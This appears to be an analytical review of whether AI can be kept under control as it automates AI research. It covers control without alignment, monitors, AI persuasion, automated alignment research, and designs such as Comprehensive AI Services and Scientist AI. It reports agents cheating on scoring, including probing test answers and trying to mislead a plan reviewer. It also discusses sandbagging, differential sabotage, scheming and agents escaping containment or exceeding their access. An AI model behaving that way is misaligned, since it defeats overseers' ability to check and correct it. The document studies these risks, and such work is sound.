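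The contest between AI alone and people with AI is less reassuring than it sounds, because people can always match an AI by doing whatever it recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, a person paired with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it. The pair plays superb chess, but the person controls very little. People working with AI could likewise remain as capable as any AI and still lose control.

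Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan repeats the condition in his talk, defending the framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement makes the future unlike the past. This is a problem for applying their thesis to the question here, because they are least sure of it where AI research capability has grown most.

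### Control without alignment

According to the guide, the main argument about safety is that people can control AI without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthroughs.

They don't want a person to approve every action, because either reviewers would approve everything without scrutiny or the company would lose business to less careful rivals. They prefer methods from ordinary engineering. Auditors test a system before its release and periodically afterwards. Monitors track it in use and alert a person when something looks wrong. Developers apply least privilege, which Stix and colleagues also advise, by giving the system only the access it needs. They also add fail-safes that put it into a harmless state if it malfunctions. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can also oversee more capable ones.

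Organisations are another check, because they usually try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it could run anything important.

A trial period works well against clumsy systems, but a system that behaved well only during the trial would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, and treat it as an engineering problem in which developers have the advantage, because they can examine the inside of a system and use better AI to detect deception. Experiments are needed to test how well this works as models improve, and some agents have already gone beyond the access their developers allowed.

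Narayanan and Kapoor also count on commercial incentives to keep AI under control, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Narayanan's group tested models that leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes whether an agent succeeds consistently. An agent with 70% accuracy might do the same 70% of its tasks correctly every time, or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. A company could safely automate work with the consistent agent, but would have to keep checking the other.

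So companies have a good reason to keep people involved. That reason weakens as AI becomes more reliable, and it is weaker still where failures are easy to recover from. It is weaker in AI research, where a company can rerun a failed experiment, than in medicine, where a hospital can't undo a wrong dose.

### Persuasion and forecasting

These controls also require that AI systems can't persuade their operators to bypass them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the control problem is much more tractable if the worry about superhuman persuasion proves unfounded. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

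*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

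The elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI still won:

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
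|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. In a final experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

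This evidence does not refute the prediction as worded. Agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice. Donating costs money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed donations as a weak test because people often give to charity voluntarily. The debaters also worked individually, whereas the prediction is mainly about teams with tools.

The reasoning behind the prediction holds up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor expected trained people to perform close to the best possible level, and thought that human slowness didn't matter for most tasks. But the AI changed opinions by over 50% more than the elite debaters did, and it needed its speed to do so.

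Self-interest may also be the wrong condition for judging the danger. A system seeking wider access would only have to convince an engineer that a result was sound or a permission harmless, which is closer to changing an opinion than to persuading someone to do something self-destructive. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could influence the people who audit them. Still, an engineer can check records and ask colleagues, and has more reason to be careful than someone chatting about policy in an experiment.

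The results on persuasion don't carry over to forecasting, which is a separate skill. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that good forecasters are already close to the "irreducible error", the part that comes from chance and that nobody can remove. A common measure of forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better.

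Suppose every event in a contest has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 70% will score 0.21 on average, and one who always says 60% will score 0.22. If nobody can improve on the 70% forecast, even a perfect AI will barely beat a mediocre person. But suppose closer study shows that half of the events have a 95% chance and the other half 45%. A forecaster who can tell the two groups apart will score about 0.15. The best possible score therefore depends on the evidence forecasters have and how well they use it.

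Alexander doubts that people have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, since evolution never selected them to forecast as accurately as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a biological limit. They argue that people forecast with data, training and software, all of which can improve, and that an expert team with fairly simple software can extract almost everything useful from the data.

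Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could be hard to refute. If the human team may use the best AI, it can copy the AI's forecasts and never fall behind. They are also unsure how much allowance to make for people's poor calibration, meaning that the probabilities people give don't match how often things happen. Poor calibration worsens a Brier score, so a generous allowance would discount much of what the test measures. A fair contest would give an AI and several trained teams the same questions about elections and wars, restrict the teams to simple software, and compare the scores without adjusting for calibration.

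### AI as a kind of institution

Other writers doubt that AI is the kind of thing that could seize control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue against seeing large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, which condense much information about people into simple summaries, such as prices and census categories. Language models do something similar with text.

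Every summary leaves something out, and the omissions can favour one group over another. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades allowed merchants to buy grain without inspecting it. But the owners of grain elevators could mix good grain with bad until the blend just qualified for a more valuable grade, at the farmers' expense. Farrell and Shalizi think the important questions about AI are likewise what it leaves out and who gains power as a result.

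Farrell and Shalizi's account usefully corrects stories about machines with ambitions, but it isn't very reassuring about control. They acknowledge that markets and bureaucracies, which have no intentions, have swept away older ways of life and often seem monstrous to the people they harm. Their argument therefore counts against an active loss of control but lends some support to a passive one. Companies also train research agents to pursue tasks over many steps, so these agents resemble something with goals more than a market price does.

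In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next leap in intelligence to come from large societies of people and AI agents, rather than from a single mind that improves itself until it dominates everything. They argue that earlier leaps, such as language and writing, came from new ways of connecting minds. They also report that even a single reasoning model does better on hard problems by simulating a debate among several points of view.

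Evans and colleagues argue that training each model with human feedback is too much like a parent correcting a child to work for billions of agents. They instead propose institutions with defined roles and AI systems that check one another, borrowing from the founders of the United States the principle that "power must check power". For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm.

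Courts work partly because the judge and the lawyers are different people with different interests. If copies of one model filled every role, they could all share a flaw and fail to notice it. An AI company whose model writes the code, reviews it and grades the work is already close to this arrangement. Evans and colleagues hold that no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself, which would rule out such an arrangement.

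### Deployment inside the company

Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, so the speed of development isn't directly relevant. But an AI agent that does research for the company that built it is already deployed, so development and deployment are no longer separate. Alexander argues that slow adoption offers little protection there, because AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and can put their latest models to work immediately. Research also gives an agent some of the access that Narayanan and Kapoor would rather withhold.

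In the talk, Narayanan takes self-improvement in the laboratory seriously but mainly offers the economic reassurance that nothing a company achieves there will suddenly put everyone out of work. That could be true even if the company lost control of its systems. Narayanan comes closer to the problem of control when warning that researchers who automate scientific peer review essentially let AI systems control the direction of progress. The same would presumably apply to a company that let AI decide which experiments were worth running.

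Narayanan and Kapoor's account of commercial competition is also less reassuring when applied to research inside AI companies. They argue that safety and success have gone together in self-driving cars. Waymo has a strong safety record and leads the market, while its rival Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. Crashes are easy to attribute, and regulators could punish a careless company. Harm from social media was much harder to trace, and market forces did little to prevent it. Research inside an AI company is more like social media, because outsiders see little of it and customers don't complain when an internal monitor fails.

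Slow adoption elsewhere might hide the danger. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a scenario in which automated research greatly speeds up AI development while most of the public and policymakers hardly notice, especially at first. Commentators would see little change around them and conclude that the AI companies had exaggerated again.

Society would still have some protection, because a system that escaped its company's control would need money, computers and people's cooperation from outside, and a more resilient society could make these harder to get. Alexander replies that a superintelligence could help a company overcome outside obstacles, for instance by influencing officials. The company could also apply Narayanan and Kapoor's methods to its own research agents by restricting what they may access and monitoring what they do. But it would have to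 choose to do this, and accept the disadvantage in a race with other companies.

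## The case that AI labour can keep safety ahead

A company that won't hold its research agents back could still assign some of them to safety work, hoping that safety research will stay ahead of capability.

### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the plan in *AI for AI Safety* (March 2025). He pictures capability as a single scale. The capability frontier is the highest level a developer has reached, and the safety range is the set of levels it can handle safely at that time. The danger is that the frontier moves beyond the safety range.

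AI labour can affect both the capability frontier and the safety range, meaning the range of capability that developers can handle safely. The capability feedback loop is recursive self-improvement, which moves the frontier faster. In the safety feedback loop, developers use systems already within the safety range to extend it, and the more capable systems they can then use safely can extend it further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to restrain it.

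He considers automated alignment research the most important use of this labour. AI could also secure the world's software so that a rogue system could break into fewer computers, which is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It could also help developers forecast risks, or help rivals check that everyone is keeping to an agreement.

The best time to use AI labour for safety work is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions around them. If developers can pause only once and do so before the sweet spot, they will have weaker tools to work with. If they wait until after it, in what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", they will be working with systems that could seize power and will have to rely on those systems choosing not to.

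There may be no sweet spot, because the abilities that make a system useful for safety might also enable it to take over. Even if there is one, companies may pass through it too quickly to benefit. Carlsmith accepts both possibilities, and admits that people have good reason to distrust a company that races towards dangerous capabilities while promising to stop at the last moment.

In a second essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith argues that people could first build an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, so they wouldn't have to work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves.

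1. Such a system is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence.
2. So if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build this system.
3. With its help, they could then do the remaining work at least as well as they would have done alone, and probably much faster.

The argument is persuasive as a comparison between two routes, but it gives little idea of how likely the better one is to succeed, since building even the first AI researcher safely might be too hard.

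Google DeepMind reached a similar plan from its assumptions about how AI will develop. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no reason for progress to stop at the human level, and they expect supervision to become harder as AI systems get further ahead of their supervisors. They also find it plausible that automated research will produce AI that speeds up research further, leaving people "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. They conclude that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking that safety requires. They expect the handover of this work to be a period of elevated risk, because people will have to decide quickly and check delegated work.

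Shah and colleagues' argument allows for very fast progress, but not for large, sudden jumps. They assume that capability grows fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort. If it does, developers can test a safety method on one generation of systems and learn something about how it will work on the next. A sudden jump would break the safety loop even if AI were doing plenty of safety research, because that research would be about a different kind of system.

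### Two speeds of research

The plan depends on how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capability research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure.

Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of some kind of research and does it *k* times as fast as people, who do the rest at their old speed. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

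speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

In an example with invented numbers, AI works 20 times as fast as people and takes over 90% of capability work but only 60% of safety work. Capability research then runs about 6.9 times as fast as before, and safety research about 2.3 times as fast. If each had been advancing by one level a year, capability now gains about 4.6 levels a year on safety. A safety range that began two levels ahead of the frontier loses its lead in about five months.

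| Share of safety work automated | Speed-up of safety research | Time until the two-level lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3 | 5 months |
| 80% | 4.2 | 9 months |
| 90% | 6.9 | The lead holds |

Faster AI makes the imbalance worse. If AI did its share of the work instantly, capability research would run 10 times as fast and safety research only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still do 40% of the safety work at their old speed. Speeding up safety research therefore requires finding out what people still do and why AI can't do it.

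Even when AI automates safety and capability research equally, developers have less time to discover that a safety method has stopped working and replace it. A two-level lead that used to represent two years of progress now represents about three and a half months.

In the example with 60% automation, safety research could also keep up if its base rate were about three times as high, for instance because the company gave it more people and computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) illustrates why this might be difficult. Its scenario follows a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which a company at full speed devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research. If the company multiplies that share by *m*, it learns about safety 0.5 + 0.5√*m* times as fast. Under this formula, giving safety research all the company's computing power, 20 times the original share,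 would make learning only 2.7 times as fast, and tripling the rate would take 125% of the computing power the company has.

That formula is an illustrative assumption, and real returns could be better. But the scenario gives another reason to start early, since capability rises through the upper half of its range in the last three months of an 18-month period. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same starting figures, treats safety research as a growing stock of knowledge. This stock lowers two dangers at every later level of capability: that of having a system in use, which accumulates each month, and that of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Early safety research therefore has longer to reduce these dangers than research done in the last few months.

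The two-speed model may be too pessimistic in assuming that each new level of capability requires the same amount of new safety work. If a method that works at one level also works at the next three, safety research can be slower than capability research and still be fast enough. The absolute amount of labour matters too. A company with the equivalent of a million AI researchers could assign a tenth of them to safety and get 100,000 researcher-years of work a year. That would be plenty for a problem that mainly requires thought, though perhaps not for one that requires long experiments or human judgement.

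### Experiments with automated safety researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open safety research problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future system that people can't fully check.

The score for this problem is the "performance gap recovered":

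(strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

For example, if the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong one would get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers three quarters of the gap.

Both models were small, and in the main task they predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. Wen and colleagues then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem, each with an isolated workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting suggestion. The agents devised and ran experiments, shared findings and code, and sent their models' predictions to a separate server for scoring. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they recovered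 97% of the gap at a cost of about $18,000.

One of their simple ideas was to train the strong model first on the half of the examples the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them. That alone recovered 68% of the gap.

The figure of 97% is probably too high, because the agents could tune their methods to the test by submitting predictions as often as they liked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on new kinds of task, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, where it still did twice as well as the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point and could have been due to chance. They suspect that they implemented it poorly,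 and a single attempt isn't enough to show whether the agents' methods work at that scale.

The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. Others worked out the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. The researchers caught and disqualified the cheating entries, but Anthropic had chosen this problem because it was unusually easy to score.

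Later experiments targeted faults that developers want to remove from real products. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten such faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour and received a score based on several tests. A separate evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

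Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average, and starting them from a human idea made no difference to their results. The comparison with the researchers favours the agents, because the agents could test and revise their methods while the researchers could not, and because the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a company could afford to run many of them.

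Another test resembles one round of Carlsmith's safety loop, in which AI helps to align a more capable system. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The result is impressive, but the audit covered only the faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

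AI has arguably already entered the sweet spot for safety work of this kind. The experiments suggest that it could soon do most of the work that developers can score reliably. In the two-speed model, the pace would then depend on the work that they can't score reliably.

### Safety work without a reliable score

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that much of the most important safety work is of this kind. A capability researcher can train a model, test it, adjust the training and test it again. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a system would do something disastrous if it had the chance, but can't safely give it that chance. The researcher has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the real system.

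Bowkis and colleagues argue that even without hidden aims, AIs doing research could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. People make such mistakes too, but reviewers might find the AIs' mistakes harder to catch. Training rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people overlook. Some errors will be unlike any that a person would make. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. There will also be far more work to review, and some of it may rest on arguments that nobody can follow.

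Combining the evidence is a problem even if each study is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers initially think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. Ten studies then each produce a result that is twice as likely for an honest model as for a schemer. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the studies are worthless if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or 50 times as high. Studies by copies of one AI model are especially likely to fail together.

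In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers won't be able to correct their mistakes in time, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. That system might then help to assess its own successor. If each generation has a 2% chance of an error that nobody notices or later repairs, the chance of at least one such error over ten generations is about 18%.

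This objection is weaker inside the sweet spot, where by definition a misjudged system can't disempower humanity and people can still correct the mistake. But they have to notice it before they rely on that system's judgement about more dangerous ones.

Carlsmith replies that alignment research is easier to check than this suggests. He agrees that capability researchers can often judge their work by whether a number went up. But he thinks a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, in which people test predictions against data and have a good record of telling strong work from weak. Conceptual research is harder to check. It is closer to philosophy, and people can do little more than think about an argument and decide whether they believe it.

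He would automate the experimental research first, and use it to find better ways of checking the conceptual research. For example, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on how to detect deception, or on whether models that behave well on tasks people can check also behave well on tasks they can't. Anthropic has a similar hope for its weak-to-strong research, since a method that let weak supervisors reliably train strong models could also help train agents for work that is hard to score.

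Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Confirming that good performance carries over from easy tasks to hard ones requires measuring performance on the hard ones, which is the original problem. Another approach is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate it until a person has to settle only one point. But some of the smaller judgements will still be difficult, and no existing method is good at recombining pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

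Researchers can test which side is right. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having people answer questions outside their field with AI help, then comparing their answers with those of experts who know the correct ones. Carlsmith's plan becomes much more plausible if the help brings non-experts close to the experts even when the evidence is complicated, but looks doubtful if the help mainly makes them more confident.

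Carlsmith also points out that the difficulty of checking AI's work holds back capability research and other sciences, so companies have a commercial reason to solve it. He doesn't rely heavily on this incentive, because AI might automate capability research well before science in general, and that might leave little time for safety.

### Deliberately bad research

An AI system with unintended aims might do safety research badly on purpose. It could hide a flaw in an experiment, or hold back good ideas, which researchers call sandbagging. Carlsmith is particularly concerned about "differential sabotage", in which power-seeking systems do poor work on safety and good work on capability. A company using such systems would see its models improving and might conclude that the systems were doing their research well.

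He sees three ways to automate alignment research in spite of this.

- The systems that do the research may not be schemers in the first place. They need only match top human researchers, and scheming might not arise by default at that level.
- Scheming may arise, but developers may be able to detect or prevent it.
- Developers may be able to get good research even from schemers, by checking the work so thoroughly that sabotage fails.

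Carlsmith finds the last of these "quite scary". It also requires the ability to judge safety research on its merits, which people lack in the conceptual areas. Much therefore depends on whether systems at this level scheme and whether developers can tell. Both questions need experiments on actual models.

The study by Chen and colleagues provides a little evidence. A monitoring model examined 1,601 attempts by the study's agents, and the researchers confirmed cheating in 39. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve their plans. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successful came from these 39 attempts.

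This is reassuring about careless or opportunistic agents but less so about determined saboteurs, because the agents studied often described their tricks openly in their reasoning, where the monitor could read them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on its reward could tamper with the scoring or select only its most favourable results.

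### Whether safety has a loop of its own

Some critics deny that safety research has a feedback loop like the one in capability research. A more capable model is directly better at capability research, but a safer model isn't necessarily better at safety research. People can trust it with more of the work, but its skill still comes from capability research. On this view, safety is at a permanent disadvantage, and further capability gains will tend to leave it further behind.

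Carlsmith partly concedes the point in a footnote. If developers stop advancing capability, they also stop getting better AI researchers for safety work, and the safety feedback loop stalls. Safety research can continue during a pause, but only with the AI systems that developers already have.

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop without this feedback, built by Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities. Software attacks a model to find requests that it should refuse but doesn't, tries out ways of retraining it, and keeps the safest version that remains useful. The cycle then repeats with that version. Across four models, the average success rate of a kind of attack that the software had not used in training fell from 86% to 31%. Such attacks succeeded 57% of the time against the best of the leading commercial models in the comparison.

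These gains are large, but they concern misuse by people more than loss of control. Zheng and colleagues also use "recursive" in a limited sense, because the method of searching for improvements never changes. Each cycle produces a safer model but not a better safety researcher. For the process to be fully recursive, the improved model would have to do better safety research on its successor, and so on for several generations. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was only one such step.

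Another objection, from a commenter on the first essay, is that the safety range isn't well defined. A company might be able to handle a system safely if it did everything right, but not with its actual staff and habits. Rival companies also have different ranges, and humanity's safety depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had simplified on purpose and had acknowledged many of these complications in earlier essays. He still finds it natural to think of risk as rising with capability unless safety keeps up. That seems fair for a rough model, but the objection matters in practice because a company could easily assume it will do everything right when it will actually be working in a hurry.

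Other critics think AI labour will be either unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment themselves. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares held in early 2024 that people at their present ability shouldn't attempt alignment at all, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. He replies that this could take a long time, and that a worldwide pause long enough to allow it would be very hard to achieve. He also argues that giving up AI labour now would discard the most powerful tool available before anyone had seriously tried to use it. Results since he wrote are evidence that AI labour can help, but they come from systems too weak to test whether it stays safe.

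Carlsmith has no clever solution to the practical problems. Companies may give safety too little money and computing power, or the AI systems that could do the research may arrive with too little time left to use them. Safety and capability research also use the same chips and staff, so a company in a race has a reason to favour capability. Chen and colleagues add that the experiments may become slower. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to test. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe it reliably. A company with excellent AI safety researchers could then still have to hold back its next model until their experiments had finished.

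## The case for automating research without autonomous agents

Carlsmith's plan assumes that AI agents will do the research and that developers must find a way to trust them. Other researchers think much of the danger comes from using autonomous agents at all. They think AI could still speed up research if companies divided the work among limited tools or relied on systems that only answer questions. That would lower propensity and access in the earlier calculation without holding back capability.

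### Research as a set of services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the idea of dividing the work. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that studies of superintelligence usually picture the mind of a single rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Drexler started instead from where AI systems come from. The argument appears as a chain of questions in slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*:

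1. AI systems come from research and development.
2. Research and development is a collection of tasks.
3. AI can automate human tasks, including these.
4. So AI can improve the technology that produces AI, and the improvement can be recursive.

No step in automating AI research requires a system that improves itself. One tool might design chips, another might prepare training data and a third might test finished models, and progress in each would help people build better versions of the others. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. In *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, Lee (2021) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, finishes the document and stops. No single service can do everything, but the collection is general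 because it can produce a new service for each new task.

As Shah (2019) explains in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler's model allows for an intelligence explosion before any single general agent exists. Drexler still expected agents to exist. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference on effective altruism, Drexler described them as useful products of the technology and said that they "are not central".

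Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works much like one of these services. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, the company's Gemini model generates candidate algorithms, automatic tests score them, and a search procedure keeps the better ones. Google DeepMind has used it for data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training. The system helps to build better AI, but people choose the problem it works on.

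### A system that estimates instead of acting

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants to build advanced AI that pursues no goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call their design Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In June 2025, Bengio launched an organisation, LawZero, to develop it with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*).

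Bengio and colleagues attribute misalignment in agents to two common training methods. Language models learn to imitate the writing of people, who have goals and sometimes deceive each other. Reinforcement learning then rewards models for getting results, including by means that nobody intended. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection.

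Bengio et al. (2025) argue that an AI system needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, goals, and affordances (the actions available to it). Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence but have no goals. Its only action would be to output the probability that an answer is true, given a question and some context.

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight:

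weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Short theories that fit the data therefore get the most weight. If two theories fit equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The inference machine averages the theories' predictions, weighted accordingly, instead of choosing one theory. Suppose two equally weighted theories explain the test results of a new training method, and the chance that the method causes serious harm is 2% under one and 40% under the other. The machine would report 21%, while a system that used only the theory with the lower estimate would report 2%.

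Scientist AI would also treat text as evidence about the world rather than something to imitate. If a document says that AI will never surpass humans, the system would record that someone wrote this and separately estimate whether it is true. Users could ask for the reasons behind an estimate, and then for the reasons behind those reasons.

Such a system could help with research by showing which experiments are worth running. An experiment will do little to show which of two rival theories is right if both give it a 90% chance of success, but a single run will be informative if one theory gives it 90% and the other 10%. People could use these estimates to choose an experiment without giving an agent the goal of making a discovery. Bengio and colleagues hope that scientists will eventually use Scientist AI to design more capable AI safely.

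Scientist AI could also check agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch. Scientist AI would predict the consequences, and separate software would compare the predictions with preset safety limits before allowing the action. But Bengio and colleagues say that the checking system must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may get around it. This would be hard to achieve, because developers would have to match the best agents without using the training methods that made those agents so capable.

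### LawZero's safety argument

Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events. A forecast that a bank will fail might cause customers to withdraw their money, and the bank would then fail. If training rewarded forecasts that came true after people had read them, a system could learn to make forecasts that caused the events they predicted.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to rule this out with what they call consequence-invariant training. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its training cannot reward or penalize it for anything that happens after it gives an answer. Developers may later include those events in the training data for a new predictor, but they may not choose between versions based on which one's answers had better effects.

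Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Here a predictor counts as dangerous if, even with a check on its answers, its chance of causing some specified harm is above a set limit, for instance because it repeatedly underestimates the risk of a harmful plan. Under certain assumptions, Bengio and colleagues prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

When all possible predictors are grouped by training score, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, with each predictor weighted by how common it is before training. *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

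Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor underestimates the danger on 20 separate questions, with a 10% chance of doing so on each. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is one in 10²⁰. But a single fault, such as a tendency to underestimate every risk that involves computer code, could cause all 20 errors, and *R* would then be about as large as the chance of that fault. Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality, but the reassurance depends mostly on *R* and *C* being small, which they argue less formally.

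They also set aside several dangers, including deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents that people build on top of the predictor, and deployments where multiple predictors interact. They concede that the network could in principle contain beliefs that never appear in its explanations. They state what the labelling of claims and facts must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it. Their argument is a good reason to try the design, but they don't present a test of a working system.

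### One research cycle under each design

Suppose a company wants a training method that uses less computing power. Someone has to propose a change, implement it, test it on a small model, select the best version and deploy it in the next large training run. Neither Drexler nor Bengio and colleagues assign every step, but their designs suggest roughly this division:

| Step | Autonomous agents | Bounded services | Scientist AI as adviser | Agents checked by Scientist AI |
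|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Agents | A tool suggests changes for a goal that people set | People, using the predictor's ratings of ideas | Agents |
| Implement | Agents | A coding tool with a fixed budget | People or a coding tool | Agents, with risky actions blocked |
| Test | Agents | A separate testing tool | People or a testing tool, with the predictor interpreting results | Agents, with risky actions blocked |
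| Select | Agents | People, using the test results | People, using the predictor's estimates | Agents or people |
| Deploy | Agents | People | People | Agents or people, if the predicted harm is below a limit |

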